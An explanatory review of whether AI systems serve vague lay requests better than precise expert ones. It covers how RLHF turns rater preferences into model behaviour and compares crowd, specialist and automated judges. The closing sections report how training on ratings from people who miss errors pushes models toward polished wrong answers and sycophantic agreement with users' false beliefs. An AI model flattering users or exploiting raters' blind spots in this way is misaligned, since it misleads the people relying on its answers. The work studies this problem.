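# Do AI Systems Serve Vague Lay Requests Better Than Precise Expert Ones, and Why?

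## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Large language models are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and write replies to written requests. A common claim is that they tend to please people who know little about a field and make vague requests, and to disappoint specialists who ask for something exact. The usual explanation is that developers adjust models according to the scores that people and programs give to answers, so if the scorers cannot tell a correct answer from one that only seems correct, training will produce answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct.

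A question about tiredness can serve as an example. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine a user who reports feeling tired and having trouble concentrating. This is a lay request, because the asker has no training in the field, and also a vague request, because it leaves open much of what would count as a good answer. A physician with a tired patient might write something closer to this:

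> A 46-year-old woman takes warfarin. Her ferritin is 12 micrograms per litre, and her haemoglobin and thyroid tests are normal. List at most five causes of her fatigue and poor concentration, ranked by likelihood. For each, give the next test, the result that would rule it out, and a first treatment with its dose. Avoid anything that interacts with warfarin. Cite a current guideline for every treatment. Stay under 300 words.

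This request is expert because the person making it has the training to judge the answer, and precise because few answers meet everything it states. By one count, it has ten requirements. Three friendly paragraphs about sleep, stress and iron, ending with advice to see a doctor, would probably satisfy the tired user. An answer to the physician that met nine of the ten requirements but got a dose wrong would fail, and the physician might notice the error at once.

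### Three things that vary separately

A vague lay request and a precise expert one differ in who asks, how much the request specifies, and who judges the answer. Everyday comparisons change all three together, but each can vary separately. A patient who has lived with an illness for twenty years can write a request as exact as a physician's, and a physician in a hurry can write a vague one. The judge can be the asker, a rater (a person who scores or compares answers, usually for pay), a specialist, another language model, or a short program that counts words. When people report their own experience with a chatbot, they are both asker and judge, so their expertise affects both how they word the request and how they check the answer.

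"Served well" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the answer satisfies the asker, or that the answer is correct and fit for use, so that the physician could safely treat the patient by it. The two are most likely to differ when the asker cannot check the answer. A user who reads that rest will cure the tiredness may be very pleased with the advice and still have an untreated illness. Satisfaction surveys can therefore help test the claim in the first sense but provide little evidence about the second.

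A vague request often has more requirements than it states. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification, the literature's word for this vagueness, as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. One of its examples is a request to plan a seven-day trip to China in July. The traveller has not mentioned visas or summer weather, but would want to know about both. The hidden intent of a request is what the asker wants but has not said. The paper also observes that a one-off user tends to count a request as successful after one satisfactory response. A developer who builds a travel service on the same model needs it to work for every traveller, and so discovers many more failures.

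To test how models handle unstated requirements, the same researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that stated some and omitted others. They ran the prompts on three models from 2024 and 2025 and checked whether the answers met each requirement, stated or not. Accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower on average when the prompt omitted it. Still, in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, which any reader can see (opening with a summary, for example), and only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather. Yang and colleagues suggest that training has built in format conventions because most tasks share them.

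The premise of the claim is already in some doubt. Adding detail to a request usually helps if the desired result stays the same and someone checks all of it. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) supports this, finding that performance rose by between 15% and 82% on average when users followed guidelines on what to include in a request for a given task. But Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on stated requirements could fall by 19% as a prompt stated more of them, especially with the smaller model they tested.

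### How a rater's choice becomes a model's behaviour

The explanation from training depends on a procedure that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to do what a user asked, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written. They then asked raters to rank between four and nine answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each recording which of two answers the rater preferred. The researchers used this preference data to train a reward model, a second network that takes a request and an answer and returns a number intended to predict how much raters would like the answer.

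The link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the number rA and answer B the number rB, then the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

When the two rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50% probability that the rater chooses answer A. A lead of 1 for answer A raises this to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 100 to every reward would not change the probabilities. For each pair, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's actual choice, so a confident wrong prediction receives a much larger penalty than a less confident one.

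Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the step that changes the language model itself. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalizes the language model for moving too far from its starting point, because errors in the reward model can give bad answers high scores. The InstructGPT team ran this step on about 31,000 customer requests without human labels, using the reward model's scores in place of raters' judgments.

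Preference data leaves out a good deal of information. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often not correct but only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. In a companion lecture, *Lecture 8*, Lambert adds that one number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste with the effects of the rater's psychology and the screen layout.

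The question about tiredness leaves raters much room for taste. Buyl and colleagues sketch several replies to it, including one that sends the user to a doctor immediately and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour, and another that declares the user healthy and recommends sleep. A rater who cares most about accuracy and one who cares most about calming the patient will choose differently, and the preference data will record the choice without the reason. The physician's request leaves less room for taste, since a drug either interacts with warfarin or does not, but a rater needs some knowledge of pharmacology to tell which answer is right. A more precise request therefore has fewer acceptable answers, but raters need more knowledge to recognise them.

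Raters who lack the knowledge can still judge answers by features that require no understanding of the subject. Lambert's chapter lists known biases in preference data towards answers that are longer, use certain formatting, open well, flatter the user, or agree with what the user already believes.

### Who the raters were, and who they are now

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. The screening test measured whether candidates recognised sensitive content, whether they ranked answers as the researchers did, and how well they replied to delicate requests. Candidates also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to assess for sensitive speech. The screening did not test knowledge of medicine, law or any other profession, which was reasonable because the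 aim was to make a model follow everyday instructions without causing offence. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, ten had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, seven had a master's degree, and none had a doctorate.

Several features of the work made faults easy to miss. The raters usually had not written the requests and had to infer what the customer meant. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label each of most comparisons. Where several people rated the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when labelling the training data, but reversed this priority for the final evaluation. They also generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, which kept out some bad labels but would also have kept out the requests that only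 a specialist could judge.

Hiring has since changed a great deal. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing were recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help AI labs improve their models, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor alone was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day by August 2026. That is roughly $130 a day each. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that hourly rate in October.

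A feature by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, excerpted at length in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, offers a reason for the change. Training on graded answers had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were unreliable for practical work, except in software, where a computer can check whether code works. Developers then paid professionals to write comparable tests for other kinds of work. This is a journalist's account, and code differs from legal or financial work in other ways that could matter, such as how much of it is available for training. Several of the hiring figures come from the vendors themselves, and the figures measure people and dollars, not the share of a model's training that specialists supply. Lambert notes that the balance between human and machine feedback in the latest models is not public.

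### Rubrics, automated graders and automatic checks

Much of what the specialists now produce is rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria for marking an answer. A rubric for the physician's request might award points for naming iron deficiency and for giving a safe dose, and deduct points for using an outdated guideline. A person with no medical training can apply some of these criteria reliably because the specialist has already identified what to look for. However, the rubric only helps them catch faults that the specialist thought to list.

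An automated grader is a language model that scores answers in place of a human rater, with or without a rubric. It costs much less than a person and can mark millions of answers. It can be accurate on narrow questions. The graders that Yang and colleagues used to check single requirements agreed with human judgement 95.6% of the time. Grading a whole answer against many requirements is harder. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, warns that using a model as the judge is circular, because it struggles with combined requirements in the same cases where the models under test fail most.

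A program can check some requirements without a judge. It can run code against tests, compare a sum with the known result, or confirm that a text has fewer than 300 words, and training can use the outcome directly as a reward. Developers can also use such requirements to create preference data. Lambert describes a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Developers can generate one poem with that condition in the prompt and one without it, then record the first as preferred. The label needs no rater, so it does not depend on what a rater notices, but it also does not measure the quality of the poem.

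### Four explanations of the gap

If laypeople with vague requests are indeed more satisfied than specialists with precise ones, there are at least four possible causes, and more than one could apply.

The simplest explanation is that a vague request has fewer requirements to miss, so AI systems could do better on it even if nothing is wrong with the training or the raters. In 2022, the InstructGPT researchers found that performance fell on requests that combined several explicit constraints, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

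Another possibility is that the model gives both groups equally faulty answers and laypeople do not notice the faults. The difference would then lie entirely in what the two groups report. The relevant quantity is the detection rate, the share of an answer's faults that a given rater notices.

A stronger version of this idea is that training amplifies the faults raters miss. If raters overlook a fault, the preference data doesn't penalize it, so the reward model doesn't learn to mark it down, and RLHF then pushes the language model towards whatever scores well. Over many rounds, answers would improve in the respects that raters can see and stagnate or worsen in the others. This account differs from simple inattention because the answers themselves change. It is also the only one of the four accounts in which a developer's choice of raters makes a model worse at specialist work than it would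 otherwise have been.

The last explanation is that few requests in the training data may resemble what experts ask, in which case a model may handle expert requests badly however good the raters are. The InstructGPT data give this some support. Half of the requests used to train the reward model were no longer than 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is shorter than the physician's request above. Contractors marked only 26.3% as containing explicit constraints other than safety ones. But short requests are not always vague, and these figures describe requests from one company's customers more than four years ago.

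Each explanation implies a different remedy:

| Explanation | What should close the gap |
|---|---|
| Fewer requirements to miss | Requests with the same number of requirements, for both groups |
| Raters who do not notice faults | One strict judge for all the answers |
| Training that amplifies what raters miss | New training on ratings from people who do notice |
| Few expert requests in the training data | More expert requests in training, with the same raters |

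### One gap, two causes

A simple calculation shows why the explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a model meets each requirement of a request with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It would then fully satisfy a request with two requirements about 90% of the time (0.95²), and one with ten requirements about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A judge who notices every miss would conclude that the model serves the shorter request much better.

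Now give the ten-requirement answers to a judge who notices only one miss in five. The model misses a given requirement 5% of the time, but this judge sees a miss only 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.2). Each requirement appears to be met with probability 0.99, and all ten appear to be met with probability 0.99 to the tenth power, which is again about 90%. In general, if p is the chance of meeting a requirement, n the number of requirements and d the detection rate, the share of answers that look faultless is

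(1 − d(1 − p))ⁿ.

The formula gives four results for this model:

| | Judge notices every miss | Judge notices one miss in five |
|---|---|---|
| Two requirements | 90% | 98% |
| Ten requirements | 60% | 90% |

A drop from 90% to 60% can therefore come from lengthening the request under a strict judge, or from replacing a lenient judge with a strict one while the request and answers stay the same. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell which happened.

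In everyday experience, people compare opposite corners of the table, a layperson with two requirements and lenient standards (98%) and a specialist with ten requirements and strict standards (60%). There is no single way to split this 38-point gap between the request and the judge, because each factor increases the other's effect: a strict judge has more chances to find fault when a request has more requirements. If the request changes first, it accounts for 8 points and the judge for 30, and reversing the order swaps these shares.

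The assumption of independence holds fairly well. Vasileva gave 15 models requests with between one and twelve constraints and checked the answers with fixed rules rather than a language model. A typical request was for a short essay on renewable energy that avoided the letter e, had exactly three paragraphs, used no word longer than eight letters and included three given words. Failures on different constraints were only weakly correlated (average coefficient 0.067), so the chance of meeting all of them was roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one. *SWE-IF* (2025) reports the same multiplicative decline in coding tasks, where most of the advanced models it tested scored below 50 on its 100-point scale once a task had three or more instructions.

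The assumption of a constant 95% fits Vasileva's data less well. The average rate for a single constraint started at 72% and fell by about 8% of its value with each constraint added. With eight constraints, the models met an individual one about 41% of the time and all eight together 5.7% of the time. (Raising 41% to the eighth power gives far less than 5.7%, presumably because the average mixes strong models with weak ones.) For GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, the chance of meeting every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints. For twelve of the fifteen models, it did so at three or fewer. Physicians don't ask for exact word counts or bans on letters, and models released since the study may do better. But if professional requirements affect models at all similarly, the example understates how quickly success rates fall as requests get longer.

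The detection rate of one in five is also an assumption, but researchers can measure it by giving the same answers to raters who differ in expertise. This also isolates the effect of the judge, because the answers stay fixed. To isolate the effect of the request, researchers must vary how much it states and have one judge mark every answer by the same standard, including the requirements that the vague version left unsaid. Neither design can show that training created the gap. To test that, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once on ratings from people who notice the faults and once on ratings from people who do not, and compare the answers.

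## Crowd raters, specialists and automated graders judging the same answers

Since 2023, several research groups have had different judges evaluate the same answers. The judges sometimes worked under different conditions, and the studies define "expert" quite differently, which limits what some of them can show about specialists.

### Answers with planted errors

Researchers can more easily tell which judge is right if they know where the errors are. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted the errors themselves. They chose 40 general questions that need no special training, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each. Six were about 100 words long: a correct answer, one with a minor factual error, one with several minor errors, one with several major errors, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. The other six had the same features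 in about 50 words. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors were harder to overlook. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a mixture of flute-playing and yoga called "Floga". The researchers read all the answers and corrected those in which GPT-4 had not followed instructions.

Judges saw two answers side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie. A crowd of 377 Americans with excellent records on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged 5,280 comparisons. A second group of 20 people judged a sample of 200. They needed a master's degree from an English-speaking country but no knowledge of the subjects in the questions, so "graduates" describes them better than "experts", the paper's term. Two early models, GPT-4 and Claude-1, also acted as judges.

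Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. Players start at the same number (here 1,000) and gain points by beating others. Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, and a 200-point lead gives 76%, with a tie counting as half a win.

In one version of the task, judges rated accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. The crowd's accuracy rating was 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors. That 8-point lead gives the correct answers an expected score of 51%, barely above chance. The graduates' ratings for the same two kinds of answer were 1,040 and 787, which gives the correct answers an expected score of 81%.

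The ratings from the version with a single overall verdict show how judges traded correctness against length:

| Answer | Crowd | Graduates | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 | 1,482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 | 1,096 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1,025 | 892 | 861 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 |

The crowd's ratings are all fairly close to 1,000, as they would be if raters had clicked carelessly. Carelessness alone would not badly harm training, because random choices pull ratings together without changing their order, and more data can compensate. But the crowd also rated long answers with several major errors (1,025) above short correct ones (970). Random choices are unlikely to explain that preference, and more data of the same kind would only confirm it.

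Overall, the graduates rated short correct answers well above long wrong ones, but they also liked length. On helpfulness, they rated long answers with several major errors (1,015) slightly above short correct ones (979), though some kinds of answer appeared in only 28 of their comparisons. GPT-4 had the strongest preference for length of all the judges. Overall, it rated long answers with several minor errors (1,206) above short correct ones (1,096), and its written explanations show that it sometimes chose a longer answer after noticing major errors in it.

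The general public can answer the questions used in this experiment, and doubting the claim about ten cups of coffee takes no medical training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that laypeople cannot judge what specialists can, although it is often taken that way. The graduates probably did better because they took more care or had more general education. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, whereas the crowd only had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Raters could therefore find some of the faults they miss, and a developer might catch many of these by paying for more time rather than for specialists.

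### Confident wording hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied errors that models made without being asked to in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. One group of crowd raters marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error. A different group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

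The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall mark. Refusing to answer lowered it by 0.95 of a point, a factual error by 0.35, and misrepresenting the material in the request by only 0.21. The second group may have overlooked the last two kinds of error, or noticed them and not cared much. Either way, a reward model trained on these marks would penalize a refusal nearly three times as heavily as a false statement.

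In a second experiment, a hidden instruction told the models to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. To estimate the true number of errors, the three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. They then compared their error rates with the crowd's, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Crowd's undercount of answers with factual errors | Crowd's undercount of answers that misrepresent the request |
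|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 5.3 points | 7.9 points |
| None | 16.2 points | 10.6 points |
| Sound authoritative | 22.3 points | 16.9 points |

Crowd raters wrongly reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be false. Overall ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although this could partly be because better answers sound more confident.

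Another result suggests how this happens. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. Raters rightly called it irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors in it, even though their instructions were to judge facts independently of the question. The raters seem to have formed a general impression first and let it affect how they judged the details.

The undercounts depend on the researchers' own labels, which Hosking and colleagues admit are not strictly unbiased. The share of real errors that raters missed could also be larger than the totals suggest, because a rater who misses an error in one answer and imagines one in another leaves the total unchanged.

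### A measured detection rate

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) directly measured a detection rate for one subtle feature of emotional support. GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The study focused particularly on endorsement, which means agreeing with the writer's account of why something happened or who behaved badly. Endorsement can be the right response to someone who has been treated unfairly, but it can also reinforce a mistaken and distressing view of events.

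Two clinically trained annotators marked 60 of the replies, and about three lay raters marked each reply with a simplified version of the same checklist. Where both annotators found endorsement, a majority of the lay raters also found it in 18 of 30 cases (60%). The corresponding figures were 86% for comforting the writer and 67% for offering another way to see the situation. Where both annotators found no endorsement, the lay majority also found none 86% of the time.

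A detection rate of 60% is three times the one assumed in the example of the ten-requirement request. If the model meets each requirement 95% of the time, the same formula gives 74% of answers that would look faultless to such a judge, when only 60% really are. Ordinary users would probably detect fewer failures, because these raters had a checklist that told them what to look for, the researchers combined several votes, and the 30 cases were relatively clear, since both annotators had to agree on them. Spotting endorsement also had little effect on how much people liked a reply. The lay raters gave the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, although in the full set of replies the friend agreed with the writer's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often.

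### Whose taste does an automated grader share?

If developers train on the verdicts of automated graders, it matters whether those graders judge like specialists or like lay users. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of both groups in dietetics and mental health. They wrote 25 requests for each field and collected one answer to each from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5. Ten registered dietitians chose the better answer to each dietetics request and explained why, and ten clinical psychologists did the same for mental health. Ten lay users per field also compared the same pairs of answers.

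| Agreement with GPT-4 on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Lay users | 80% | 80% |
| Specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Lay users, GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |
| Specialists, GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |

Guessing would produce about 50% agreement. The specialists agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, so their own disagreements don't fully explain their low agreement with GPT-4.

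The written reasons help explain the difference. Dietitians rejected answers that made misleading statements about carbohydrates or gave ketogenic diet advice that could harm someone with diabetes. A psychologist objected strongly to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems, and its explanations tended to restate the request or the answer. Both the specialists and GPT-4 cited clarity as a strength, but GPT-4 usually applied the term to detailed answers and the specialists to short, plain ones. One psychologist praised an answer for its brevity because too much information could worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

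Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 sided with lay users because its developers had tuned it on lay preferences. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and GPT-4 and lay users may both favor detailed answers for unrelated reasons. The study is also small. All eight percentages in the table are multiples of four, which would fit a comparison of one verdict for each of 25 requests. If so, the gap between lay users and specialists is four requests in dietetics and five in mental health, and telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed one verdict per group. The researchers report the gap as statistically significant, but the effect of the expert instruction is too small to support a firm conclusion.

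### Newer graders, with and without rubrics

Later results mostly point the other way. In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8-Max and human raters all marked the same replies. The models' agreement with trained annotators, measured by kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.63 and 0.72. Their agreement with lay raters was only between 0.30 and 0.42. Unlike Szymanski and colleagues, Chi and colleagues gave the models a detailed rubric and asked which behaviours a reply contained, not which reply was better. The lay ratings were also much less consistent than the trained annotators' ratings, which would lower their agreement with any judge.

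Two studies from November 2026 return to SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries that three people with a background in summarisation research and five crowd raters had scored separately. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) scored the summaries with Qwen2.5 models of six sizes. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06. Each crowd rater's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the scores were not random. However, they varied with the news article and hardly at all with the program that had summarised it, so they were of no use for telling good summarisers from bad ones.

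Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, used the same summaries to study the internal activity of two graders, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. Both graders' scores agreed moderately with the experts' on coherence, factual consistency and relevance, but agreement on fluency was worse than chance. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict the experts' scores from the graders' internal activity. In most cases, including on fluency, its predictions matched the experts' scores better than the graders' own scores did. Some disagreement with specialists may therefore arise when a grader converts its internal representation of a text into a score, rather than from a lack of relevant information.

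Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) made a similar comparison in political science in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They had 13 models, 165 crowd workers and three doctoral students (the researchers themselves) classify texts from 14 published studies with the same instructions. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the students much less often. Clearer instructions raised agreement among the students and between students and models, so at least some of the apparent difference between judges comes from vague instructions.

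Rubrics remove some of this vagueness, and automated graders that use them agree well with experts. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial tasks, a rubric raised the correlation between an automated grader's marks and an expert's from 0.20 to 0.63. In *PRBench* (2025), which uses criteria written by specialists to assess answers to high-stakes professional questions, two of the three graders agreed with the specialists about as well as the specialists agreed with each other (kappa of about 0.60 and 0.59, respectively). In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), automated graders marking single criteria matched financial analysts slightly more often than the analysts matched one another. Law seems to leave more room for error. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), strong graders agreed well with lawyers but sometimes accepted a wrong legal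 concept that resembled the right one.

These results say less than they seem to about whether graders share a specialist's judgement, because the rubric has already settled what matters.

Choosing between whole answers without a rubric is closer to what Szymanski and colleagues tested, and the results there are mixed. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared four AI systems' answers to questions in the physicians' own specialties. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same pairs. The graders generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but not about the order of the rest. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as the physicians' and −1 the reverse, Gemini scored 0.47, Claude 0.27 and GPT-5.5 −0.20. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, which the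 physicians had ranked last. Combining the three graders did not help (−0.07).

With only four systems to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers the score from 1 to 0.67, so these numbers exaggerate small differences. The winning system, OpenEvidence, is a specialised medical tool whose maker also ran the surveys. Still, the results are fairly strong evidence that current models don't reliably reproduce specialists' preferences. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a somewhat better result for an older model, GPT-5-Thinking, which agreed with the majority of three experts on the better of two answers 75% of the time.

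The gap has therefore narrowed a lot for specific criteria and much less for overall preference. The finding that automated graders agree more with laypeople than with experts does not apply to every task, since their judgments of emotional support and news summaries were closer to the experts'.

### When the specialists disagree

Low agreement with specialists is evidence against a grader only if the specialists agree among themselves and are right. The first condition can be put into numbers. Suppose that one of two answers really is better and that each specialist independently identifies it with probability q. Two specialists then agree with probability

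q² + (1 − q)²,

because they are either both right or both wrong. A grader that is right with probability g agrees with a single specialist with probability

gq + (1 − g)(1 − q).

If specialists agree 75% of the time, q is about 0.85, and even a perfect grader would agree with any one of them only about 85% of the time. The formulas can also be used to estimate g from published agreement rates. The table includes a small comparison from *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), in which a GPT-5.5 grader and human experts chose between AI-written research reports.

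| Study | Grader with specialist | Specialist with specialist | Implied accuracy of grader | Implied accuracy of specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues, dietetics | 64% | 75% | 70% | 85% |
| Szymanski and colleagues, mental health | 60% | 72% | 65% | 83% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 68% | 58% | 95% | 70% |
| *FinResearchBench II* | 85% | 81% | 94% | 89% |

By this calculation, GPT-4 was clearly worse than the dietitians and psychologists, while the two newer sets of graders were more accurate than a typical specialist. But the third row is based on only ten pairs of reports, and within its margin of error the accuracy could be as low as 60%. The calculation also assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. If graders and specialists both overrate long answers, they will agree more often, and their shared mistake will raise the calculated accuracy.

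Such shared mistakes are quite possible. The physicians in the clinical study also tended to favor longer answers, as every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. The longer answers may have been better, but the graduates who judged the planted errors show that well-qualified people can reward length even when the content is wrong. Agreement among graders is not a reliable guide to accuracy either. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked models whether news summaries were faithful to their sources. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, yet a smaller model trained for the task matched the human labels better than either.

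In some fields it is doubtful that one right verdict exists. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers about mental health with a shared rubric. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

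Some raters were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews each psychiatrist gave a coherent reason, so the disagreement was not careless. One psychiatrist put immediate safety first, another wanted to keep the person talking, and the third gave more weight to cultural background. An average of their scores would reflect a position none of them held. Adding more psychiatrists would make that average more stable but would not resolve the disagreement.

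How good a grader looks can depend on what it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, found that automated graders agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one study, the same grader scored 83% when it had to match any one of the experts and 51% when it had to match the majority. Neither figure shows whether the grader or the experts were right. That would require checking the answers against something other than opinion, such as a known dose or what later happened to the patient.

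## Training a model on ratings from people who cannot check

If lay raters overlook errors that specialists catch, a developer who trains on lay ratings may teach a model to make those errors. For example, if one answer to the physician's request about warfarin is terse and correct and another is polished but gets a dose wrong, a lay rater might prefer the second.

Experts who compare the two answers prefer A 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.9/0.1), or +2.20. A reward model trained on enough of these choices would score A well above B.

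Lay raters notice the wrong dose only 20% of the time, and then choose as the experts do. Otherwise they choose B 70% of the time because it reads better. Overall they pick A with probability

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42,

which gives a reward difference of ln(0.42/0.58), or −0.32. The sign has changed, so the reward model now scores the wrong answer higher. A developer who looked at the data would see only a fairly even split, and might take it for a difference in taste.

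Collecting more labels from the same raters makes a wrong majority more likely. The chance that a majority favors A is about one in five with 25 labels, about one in 20 with 101, and less than one in a million with 1,001.

Adding experts does help. If a share e of the labels comes from experts, A wins a majority when

0.9e + 0.42(1 − e) > 0.5,

so more than one label in six must come from an expert. Just above that share, the reward for being correct is tiny. Even if experts supply half the labels, the difference is only +0.66, less than a third of what experts alone would produce. The threshold also depends on how attractive the polish is. If raters who miss the error choose B 90% of the time, experts must supply more than three labels in eight.

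The other remedy is for lay raters to catch more mistakes. With no experts, A wins once the detection rate exceeds one third. This matters for comparing lay and expert requests because the same raters could be above that rate on everyday questions and below it on pharmacology. Training on their choices would then improve the model's everyday answers and worsen its pharmacology answers. But anyone who asks about warfarin would get the polished mistake, including patients, who would be less likely than experts to complain.

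### How training enlarges a small bias

The raters in the example prefer the wrong answer only slightly, and RLHF can turn this into a strong tendency. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the procedure. In it, the odds that the trained model writes A rather than B are its original odds multiplied by

exp(β(rA − rB)),

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the model originally writes A and B equally often. With the lay raters' reward, it writes the correct answer 42% of the time when β is 1, 17% when β is 5 and 4% when β is 10. With the experts' reward, it already writes the correct answer 90% of the time when β is 1.

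Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that, with unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry formula, raters' average log-odds of preferring agreeing answers to correcting ones determine which kind gets the higher average reward. Gentle training then moves the model toward that kind. Because log-odds grow quickly near certainty, a few comparisons in which almost every rater rejects a blatant error can outweigh many in which raters mildly prefer the wrong answer. The size of the shift also depends on how often the model already gives each kind of answer, so a model that almost always gives the correct one will change little.

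To test whether real reward models have this bias, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers rose, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less common on the others.

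This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it concerns people with false beliefs about general knowledge, who are more likely to be laypeople than specialists. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which was too agreeable, also affected ordinary users. Training on biased ratings can therefore harm laypeople, the group that is well served according to the original claim.

Careless raters are a smaller danger than biased ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped a share of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained two reward models on the result. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for one model and 33% for the other, but accuracy did not fall to chance until 50% were swapped.

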